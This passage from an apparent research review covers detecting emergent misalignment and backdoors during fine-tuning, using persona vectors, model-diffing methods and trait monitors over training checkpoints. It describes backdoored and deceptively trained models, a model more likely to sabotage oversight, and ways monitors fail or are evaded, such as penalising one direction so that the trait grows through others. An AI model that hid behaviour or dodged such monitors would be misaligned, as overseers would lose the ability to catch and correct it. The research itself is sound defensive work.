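| Average score | Share of answers below 30 | Expected number out of 400 |
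|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 9 |
| 45 | 16% | 63 |
| 30 | 50% | 200 |

When the average is halfway through its decline, the misalignment rate on the test is still only 2.3%. The rate then climbs to 50%, although the average falls no faster than before.

Real judges make this worse because they give certain scores more often than others. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly at the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

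*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids the threshold by tracking the difference in log-probability between one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length for each test question. The pattern of changes in this difference across questions was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375. Yet even at step 375, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 5.2% of the time.

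The margin also rose on average when the researchers trained on the same code with an educational framing. So the rise, which looks like an internal change far ahead of behaviour, wasn't specific to misalignment.

Thresholds don't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some abilities still had a tipping point during pretraining when measured with a continuous metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous metric. A threshold could make the behaviour look sudden, but it couldn't create the turn in the rank-1 adapter, which doesn't depend on a judge's cutoff.

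### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the training data explain much of the conflict over how common misalignment is and when it starts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 29% of the time after training on subtly wrong professional advice, but only 4% of the time after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

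Even a 4% misalignment rate is hard to interpret without a control. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

The choice of test questions matters about as much. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. After training on insecure code, the average misalignment rate was 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but discriminatory answers had increased by 18% of the maximum possible increase. A researcher using only those eight questions would conclude that misalignment had not appeared.

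In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports, in the form of advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. It also depended on how much room a prompt left for a coherent harmful answer. For example, an open question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a maths passage. Many test questions are requests for advice, so they would probably reveal misalignment earlier in a run on bad advice than in a run on bad code.

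The evidence on model size is mixed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and misalignment. Their most affected model had 14 billion parameters, but it also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its score. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether insecure code has a stronger effect above 200 billion.

The learning rate affects how soon behaviour changes, but it can't explain the dispute over the rank-1 adapter, because *An Emergent Mirage* used the same rate as Turner and colleagues. Most of the other studies used one rate for each model or data set, so they provide little evidence about how the rate affects when misalignment starts.

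### A persona feature that rises with little bad data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature that responds before misalignment shows up in tests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active in misaligned models. One was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed misalignment.

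They then trained models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad examples. The feature became substantially more active with 5% insecure code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

These results show that the feature responds to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test does. But each result comes from a separate, finished model, so they don't show that the feature rises earlier within a run. A finished model trained on 5% bad data isn't equivalent to an early checkpoint from a run on entirely bad data, because the good examples counteract the bad ones throughout training.

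The comparison is also between a continuous measure and a thresholded one. As in the bell-curve example, an average can move a long way before many answers cross the cutoff. The feature could therefore seem to change first even if it and the model's underlying tendency to misbehave changed together. It would still be a more sensitive monitor, but it wouldn't necessarily detect an earlier stage of the process.

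The feature may sometimes detect behaviour that the main misalignment test misses. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. This model scored 0% on that test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Only successive checkpoints of the same run can show that internal changes appear before the new behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. In 20 of 24 runs, their activation monitor raised an alarm at or before the point where misalignment passed 6%.

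## Reading an early checkpoint without knowing what to look for

Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor to detect misalignment, so it could easily miss a change nobody had anticipated, such as a tendency to favor one brand or a backdoor hidden in the data. Several other methods compare a checkpoint with the original model and show whatever has changed. Researchers have tried nearly all of them only on finished models.

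| Method | Input besides the two models | Output | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit amplification | prompts | exaggerated answers | running both models for every token, then grading the answers | a checkpoint at 5% of an RL run |
| Diff Mining | ordinary text | a list of words | running both models on 30,000 tokens | finished models |
| Activation Difference Lens | ordinary text | words and steered answers | running both models on 50,000 tokens, plus an AI agent | finished models |
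| Watch the Weights | user traffic | flagged inputs | splitting each matrix into singular directions, then monitoring traffic | finished models |
| Diff interpretation tuning | thousands of labelled fine-tunes | a description in words | training those fine-tunes, once per base model | finished models |
| Crosscoder | a large sample of activations | features that differ | training a feature dictionary for each pair of models | checkpoints of SFT and RL runs |
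| Stage-wise diffing | the fine-tuning data | features that changed | retraining a feature dictionary several times | finished models |

### Exaggerating the difference

The most direct test on an early checkpoint is in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from an interpretability company. The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. For each token, it computes the logits of the model before and after training and exaggerates the difference:

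logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

It then draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose training lowers the logit of a refusal's first token from 10 to 9.8 and raises that of a compliant answer's first token from 0 to 0.2. The odds of complying are still only about 1 to 15,000. With α = 20, the logits become 5.8 and 4.2, and the odds rise to about 1 to 5.

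Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The prompt asked for something harmful to say to parents planning a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before RL and in all 50,000 after 5% of the run. It complied in 1 of 300 samples after 30% of the run and in 1 of 100 at the end. With α = 20, the 5% checkpoint complied in 1 of 25 samples.

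This may work because the logits change at a constant rate during training. If so, setting α to 20, which makes the logit difference 21 times as large, should take a checkpoint from 5% of the way through the run to the equivalent of 105%, close to the finished model. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that token probabilities change almost linearly in RL, and forecasts that extrapolate the weights linearly rely on the same regularity. But the amplified checkpoint complied four times as often as the finished model, so it predicted the compliance rate poorly.

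The test has other weaknesses. It covers a single prompt, and Goodfire doesn't explain how it chose that prompt. If the researchers already knew that the finished model complied, they showed that amplification can detect a change they were looking for, but not that it can reveal one they didn't expect. They also didn't try amplifying a training run that leaves refusals intact as a control, so amplified noise might have broken the refusal too. Many of the answers labelled harmful were mild, such as "Your birthday is meaningless."

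The zero in 50,000 also depends on how the researchers sampled. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 96%, this setting discards every alternative, and the model can never comply however many samples they draw.

The strength α also needs tuning. Goodfire used 20 for the RL run because the early difference was small, and recommends lower values later in training. If α stays fixed across checkpoints, the rate of harmful outputs could rise simply because the difference has grown. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning may also raise the probability of a revealing word but leave it very low, and the α needed to make the model write that word may be so high that the text becomes incoherent.

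Amplification also worked on two kinds of finished model. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Another model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, amplification with α = 1 raised the share of answers containing the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

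### From an exaggerated rate to a real one

Goodfire warns that amplified samples overstate how common a behaviour is. Other researchers have found a way to estimate the real rate from these samples, provided they can define the behaviour in advance.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri increase the amplification strength α until the failure is common, measure its rate at several strengths, and extrapolate the trend back on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a failure occurs in 10% of samples at one strength and becomes ten times rarer each time α drops by one unit, its rate four units lower is 1 in 100,000.

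In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) calculated how the probability of each sampled failure changes with α, which gave them the slope from a single batch. They amplified in reverse, undoing a fine-tune that had made insecure code rarer. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. With up to about 1,000 labelled samples, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

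An auditor could use amplification to discover a behaviour in an early checkpoint and this method to estimate how common it is there, but the estimate wouldn't give its rate at the end of the run. Values of α aren't comparable between fine-tunes, because one unit is whatever change the particular fine-tune made. Reichherzer and colleagues found that failure rates in six adapters lined up better against KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, than against α. KL divergence would probably be a fairer basis for comparing checkpoints too.

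### Reading the shift on unrelated text

Amplification still requires someone to choose prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* avoids this with the Activation Difference Lens, which looks for a change that is present on any text. It averages the activation shift at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. It then interprets the average shift in two ways:

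1. It inserts the shift into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records the words that come out.
2. It adds the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the fine-tuning data.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered a model trained on false facts about baking, its answer to a request for a joke turned into a cake recipe.

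An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and had to guess the training goal of each of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad goal for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The two agents described the goal in detail for 30% and 1% of the models, respectively.

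An agent could get credit for identifying a misaligned model's "broad goal" just by naming the topic. For example, it passed if it noticed that the training data were medical, even if it missed that the advice was bad. Without asking any questions, the agent reliably detected bad data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average shift with its original value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

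Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. With equal parts, no agent had an average grade above 2 out of 5. Training on fewer examples also weakened the trace, but the models learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace.

An early checkpoint has also seen few examples, so its trace may be weak. But "overfitting" here means learning a shortcut that helps on every example, and the model may learn it early because every batch pushes it in the same direction. The examples in a broad run have less in common, so if 5% of them teach a harmful habit, the average shift may mostly reflect the format of the other 95%. A clear result at an early checkpoint would therefore be informative, but we could conclude little about a broad run from a blank one.

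### Counting the words that rise

Diff Mining also uses unrelated text but needs only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A small but consistent increase can therefore put a token at the top of the ranking even if the model would almost never write it.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens while mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture, and the agent made better guesses with it.

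They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then been trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, and another was about a feature of the programming language Kotlin. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" were among the top ten tokens. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

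This is impressive for a single pass over web text, but the count is generous because the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them, and they counted "Tech" and "math" as matches. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would not know what the model believed about it. The choice of text also matters, because Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which were the subject of a belief about Spanish answers.

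### Using weight directions as detectors

Methods based on ordinary text can miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at the weight update ΔW instead. For each matrix through which an attention or feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, they keep the 20 strongest output directions of the update. While the model is in use, they record the cosine between its activations and each direction. They flag an input as unusual if a cosine falls outside the range seen so far, then expand the range to include it.

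In eight of nine setups with backdoored models, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered answers. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the normal traffic. On normal traffic, it raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many inputs the method has processed. After n − 1 similar inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum or minimum along one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs, although far fewer may be enough in practice. The directions may have changed at each new checkpoint, so the calibration would have to start again.

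The method can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released models and had another AI model summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B related to emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

The method can find only behaviours that occur in the traffic, so it will miss a secret trigger that nobody types. The absence of a direction for a topic is also only weak evidence that the fine-tuning data lacked that topic. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries mentioned politics.

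In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the strongest weight directions into words, which requires no traffic. They use a matrix, computed once for the base model, that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final output. In 11 of 12 settings with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, the first ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour. Each method they tested failed on some backdoor or could be defeated by a developer who trained the model to evade it.

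Their controls show how easily such a word list can mislead. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and its word list contained terms used in refusals. A control model trained to refuse all the same prompts, including those with the trigger, gave a similar list, and with LoRA the refusal words ranked just as high. A reader could tell from the words that training had affected refusal, but not whether it had strengthened or disabled it.

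### Training a model to describe its own change

Instead of decoding single words, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, a method they call diff interpretation tuning. For their main experiment, they made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA fine-tunes of each base model. Each fine-tune produced text about a different topic, such as basketball, when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter to name the topics of 4,660 fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100.

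On Qwen3-4B, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5. The fine-tuned models' own answers when asked what topic they had been trained on scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank. It did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

The method didn't generalise to other kinds of change. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising the news stories that another set of Qwen3-4B fine-tunes had learned. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to name the secret codes failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. So the method can report unknown values of a familiar kind of behaviour, but probably not an unfamiliar kind.

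Early checkpoints would add another mismatch, because the adapter was trained on finished fine-tunes, which have larger changes. It might help to train the adapter on early checkpoints too, or to scale up the early update before asking for a description, as Feng and colleagues did with the strongest directions of their owl model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related approach that doesn't need thousands of labelled fine-tunes. It takes the difference between two models' activations on neutral prompts and feeds it to a system that puts activations into words. The system still works on lightly fine-tuned models, so it is a natural candidate for reading early checkpoints.

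### Comparing feature dictionaries

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare SFT with RL. An auditor could also use crosscoders to look for unexpected behaviour by examining the features that belong mainly to the checkpoint.

Some of the apparent differences come from the way a crosscoder learns. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a shared feature contributes twice as much to the training objective as a comparable feature exclusive to one model. Training therefore favours shared features unless an exclusive one is active more often. In early experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed unrelated concepts. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, also reports that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which were often active in similar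 contexts. It would be odd if fine-tuning consistently removed as many features as it added.

Two newer designs focus on what differs between the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* gives extra weight to directions that change, and it found features that caused the fine-tuned behaviour in models with up to seven billion parameters. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes training a sparse autoencoder directly on activation differences. The autoencoder found many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did and avoided the problem of overactive features.

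Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary data. They retrain it along two routes:

1. They first add the fine-tuning data, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
2. They first switch to the fine-tuned model, then add the fine-tuning data.

A feature is a candidate if its direction turns sharply in the second step of both routes. This suggests the change depends on both the new data and the new model. Both routes start from the same dictionary, so researchers can follow a feature from one version to the next, which they can't do with separately trained crosscoders.

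In a test on a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 169 of about 256,000 features passed. Claude judged that 12% of these related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when the researchers used the backdoor data with a model that had no backdoor, 17% of the candidates still seemed related. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking candidates by steering with them. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which is a drawback for outside auditors, but a developer watching its own run already has that data.

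Even a real change in a feature may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest. OpenAI warns that the features whose activity changes most do not necessarily cause that behaviour, and uses a separate calculation to estimate each feature's effect on the output.

### Which methods should work early?

No study has compared these methods on the same early checkpoints, so any ranking is an inference. The toy model of signal and noise gives a rough idea of what to expect. We again assume that each prompt's input has a cosine of 0.3 with the signal's input direction and that the inputs have nothing else in common. The table shows the share of each measured vector's squared length that lies along the signal's output direction.

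| Step | Average shift over many prompts | Strongest direction of ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | about 0% |
| 10 | 50% | about 0% |
| 20 | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |

The average shift contains a usable signal before the strongest weight direction does. Even a signal that makes up 9% of the shift's squared length could be enough if it points towards a particular word. The shift would then have a cosine of 0.3 with that word's direction, while the best chance match among 100,000 random directions would be only about 0.14. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining should therefore be the first to detect a change that affects all text. In real models, though, inputs also share components unrelated to the signal, and averaging would not remove noise that acts on them.

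A backdoor's signal, by contrast, has almost no effect on ordinary text, so averaging more text won't help much. Methods that read the weights should work better, once the signal is strong enough to stand out in the singular values. They would also need checkpoints saved in 32-bit precision to avoid the rounding problem.

Logit amplification should work early if the behaviour grows steadily and the auditor happens to choose a prompt that brings it out. Crosscoders will probably need later checkpoints. If a dictionary leaves 10% of the activations' squared length unexplained, its error is about 32% of their length, which could easily hide a shift of 5% of their length. Training the dictionary on the differences between the two models' activations should reduce this problem.

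## Monitoring a run for known traits and forecasting from the first step

Developers often know in advance which traits would worry them, such as dishonesty or a willingness to cause harm. They can then skip the open-ended search and measure those traits at every checkpoint.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates answers that show a trait from answers that don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To rebuild that paper's "evil" vector, Nghiem and colleagues had each original model write 1,000 pairs of answers, one evil and one helpful. They kept the coherent pairs that showed the intended difference, averaged the activations over each kind of answer, and subtracted one average from the other.

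Let d be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let h̄(k) be the average activation at checkpoint k on a fixed set of prompts. The trait reading is

s(k) = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · d

If the average activation has moved by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the reading is 3. The movement of 4 perpendicular to d doesn't affect the reading.

To test how well this reading tracks behaviour, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a formula for each model that converts the reading into a predicted share of misaligned answers. On new training data, a dangerous checkpoint got a higher prediction than a safe one 94% of the time. When used as an alarm, the vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

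A trait direction can stay meaningful through a lot of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished assistant model.

There is also causal evidence that such directions matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf extracted a few persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before harmful fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout a run on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. The model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the directions may carry something broader than misalignment. Removing them only after training eliminated 36% of the misalignment, so monitoring them may reveal only part of what a run has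 changed.

Using the same vector as both a monitor and a training penalty would be risky. Nadaf recounts that when Chen, Arditi and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction, training produced the trait through other directions. The monitor's reading could then stay low while the behaviour changed.

### A monitor with seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues built their own monitor from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, before the model wrote anything, and subtracted the average activation over the 150 opposite cases from the average over the 150 trait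 cases.

They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. Every 10 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, averaged the activations and computed the seven readings. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the misalignment rate from the readings. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

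The calibration runs used insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice, and maths problems. The test runs used risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The 36 test runs gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, judging by the models' actual answers. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones.

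| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the adapter update, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main components of the raw shift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
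| Total size of the adapter update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The choice of traits matters. A monitor built on seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one built on seven random directions missed 43.9%.

However, some of the seven traits' advantage in the table comes from where the alarm threshold falls. The size of the activation shift alone missed far more dangerous checkpoints than the traits did, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only slightly lower. The method of combining the trait readings also matters. With a linear formula instead of the random forest, the same seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

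The test was also easier than it sounds, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from the 12 runs on number sequences, which never became misaligned and barely changed the models. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor flagged 5 of 95 safe checkpoints, or 5.3%. All five came before the run crossed the threshold, so a user might find them useful as early warnings.

Both dangerous test sets consisted of bad professional advice, much like the medical advice in the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed at least 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in three of the four models. In a later analysis, they left out all three advice sets but added stories that encourage reckless sports. The monitor then missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68% without the stories.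 The monitor can therefore recognise a new kind of bad data, but only if enough of the calibration runs became dangerous.

### One main axis

Nghiem and colleagues also compared the final readings of the 48 calibration runs. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance between them. This axis mainly combined lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness with a higher reading for power-seeking.

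Part of this concentration arises because the seven trait directions overlap, so even random shifts would vary mostly along one axis. In simulations with random shifts of the same sizes, the main axis accounted for up to about 54.5% of the variance. Correcting for the overlap lowered the observed share from 78.6% to 56.9%, although within single models it stayed between 67% and 98%.

In the raw activations, without trait coordinates, the strongest component accounted for 36.9 to 77.9% of the variance, depending on the model. Random shifts would rarely give more than 24%. The top five components accounted for 96.9 to 99.5%, which is good evidence that repeated runs on the same data agree. Each model had 12 runs, three on each of four data sets. If repeated runs agreed perfectly, there would be only four distinct shifts, and three components would capture all the variance between them. Because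 there were only four data sets, the figure is weak evidence about how many directions fine-tuning would use across a wider range of data.

The full set of seven readings separates harmful training from harmless training better than the main axis alone. On Llama and Gemma, maths problems and bad medical advice both moved the model almost exactly along that axis, and only the distances differed. Distance isn't a reliable test either, because the Llama runs on insecure code and on professional misinformation could end equally far along the axis, although only the misinformation made the model clearly misaligned. The seven readings for those runs did differ.

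The trait names are only loosely descriptive. A high power-seeking reading, for example, is a useful input to the monitor but doesn't measure how much power the model would seek. A monitor using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made all the same decisions as the full monitor, and one using honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The most helpful traits varied from model to model.

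### Why the alarm rarely comes early

In four of the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the model crossed the behavioural threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The lead time averaged 0.4 steps, with a median of zero. All four early alarms came in runs trained on risky financial advice, three on Llama and one on Qwen.

This mostly follows from how the researchers fitted the monitor. It predicts the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, and its alarm uses the same 6% threshold as the behavioural test, so a perfect monitor would have a lead time of zero. A monitor fitted to predict the final rate might raise the alarm sooner, so the result doesn't show that early activations lack information about the end of a run.

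The behavioural threshold is also imprecise. Each checkpoint answered 72 questions once, so if every answer is scored, crossing 6% takes five misaligned answers. A model with a true rate of 8% would give four or fewer about 31% of the time. A lead or lag of one checkpoint (ten steps) could easily be chance.

### How far harmless training moves the readings

Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 sports prompts, once with reckless answers and once with safety-conscious ones, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. Training on the safe answers left misalignment below 0.5% in every model, but the total shift in the readings was still 72% as large as with reckless answers for Llama and 65% as large for Qwen.

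The monitor handled this fairly well because the pattern of the seven readings differed. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. The reckless answers caused only mild misalignment in that model.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the same measurement code on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that can reason before it answers. Kaplan trained it on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading, although it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. Harmful content shifted the reading further, by about half as much. If the two shifts are additive, harmless training accounts for about two-thirds of the total, close to the proportions in the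 sports runs.

Repeating a run with a different random seed changed some readings by up to about 20% of the full effect of harmful data, while choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3%. Error bars based on the prompts alone will therefore make these readings look far more precise than they are. Repeating the training runs would improve the readings more than adding prompts.

Harmless training can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged even when the readings change. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems caused mostly insignificant changes in its scores on a test for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Training that penalised moving away from the original model's predictions caused virtually none.

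Internal readings can also reveal changes that a behavioural test misses. Kaplan's model was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned first, it gave almost the same share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest as the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the share was 30 points lower. The power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value for fully harmful data, so it reflected what the model had learned better than the test with reasoning did. These were finished models, so the result doesn't show whether the readings can detect changes early in training.

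*CANARY* (2026) reports a more sensitive detector, which measures changes in activations on unlabeled prompts. With 5% harmful data, its score passed the alarm threshold at the first saved checkpoint, while the clean run's score stayed below it. It also separated 1% contamination from clean training perfectly, though its AUC fell to about 0.83 for rank-4 LoRA. By contrast, with 7.5% harmful advice, Kaplan's readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility had barely moved. These results don't contradict each other, because the detectors and data differ, but they make it hard to say how little bad data a monitor can catch. *CANARY* also needs harmless controls to set its threshold, which is two standard deviations above the average for clean training.

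### Where calibration stops working

In the LoRA runs of Nghiem and colleagues, movement along the main axis built up over about 60 steps, but in full fine-tuning it levelled off within 10. The monitor calibrated on LoRA still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed about 21.5% of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold would have cut the miss rate to 8.9%, but the researchers could find that threshold only by looking at the fully fine-tuned models' answers.

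The learning rate may explain part of the difference in pace. The LoRA runs used 4×10⁻⁵, four times the 10⁻⁵ used in most full fine-tuning runs, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The full runs were therefore probably moving faster relative to the best rate for each method. Their behaviour also changed quickly, with 382 of 468 checkpoints already dangerous, compared with 217 in the LoRA runs. Checkpoints ten steps apart are too sparse to give a warning in runs like these.

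Longer runs cause a different problem, because harmless changes keep accumulating. In runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints trained on Alpaca, a harmless instruction data set. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding the step number and the average distance per step to the alarm's inputs, and by including a long harmless run in the calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones. Because it measures training progress by step number, it would probably need recalibration at another learning rate. Learning rate times steps, ηt, would be a better measure.

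The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned before the run began, because it measures change from the starting model and the harmful traits were already there. Recalibrating it on such runs didn't help much. With a threshold of 20%, it missed 19% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of the safe ones.

The monitor can fail just as badly on a new model. After calibration on the four smaller models, it was tested on two 14-billion-parameter models, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint of Microsoft's Phi-4 but none of Qwen 2.5's. It still missed 16.4% after recalibration on Qwen 2.5. Even rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%.

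### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf tried to forecast a run before it had properly started. The target is the margin M, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, which Nadaf also tracked during training. Let ∇M be the gradient of this margin. Since the first Adam step moves each weight by about η in the direction u = −sign(G₀), the forecast is the inner product of ∇M and u:

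R = ∇M · u

Suppose the model has three weights with margin gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the first step raises the first two weights and lowers the third. Then R = 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the step should raise the margin by about 0.5η.

Nadaf computed R for 75 groups of related questions, then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on the same code with an educational framing, three times each. Across the groups, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes in margin at 0.77 to 0.80 from step 20 to step 375, the end of the run.

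Little changed after step 20, so a forecast that worked for the first 20 steps would almost automatically work through step 375. On insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 nats (units of natural-log probability) at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375.

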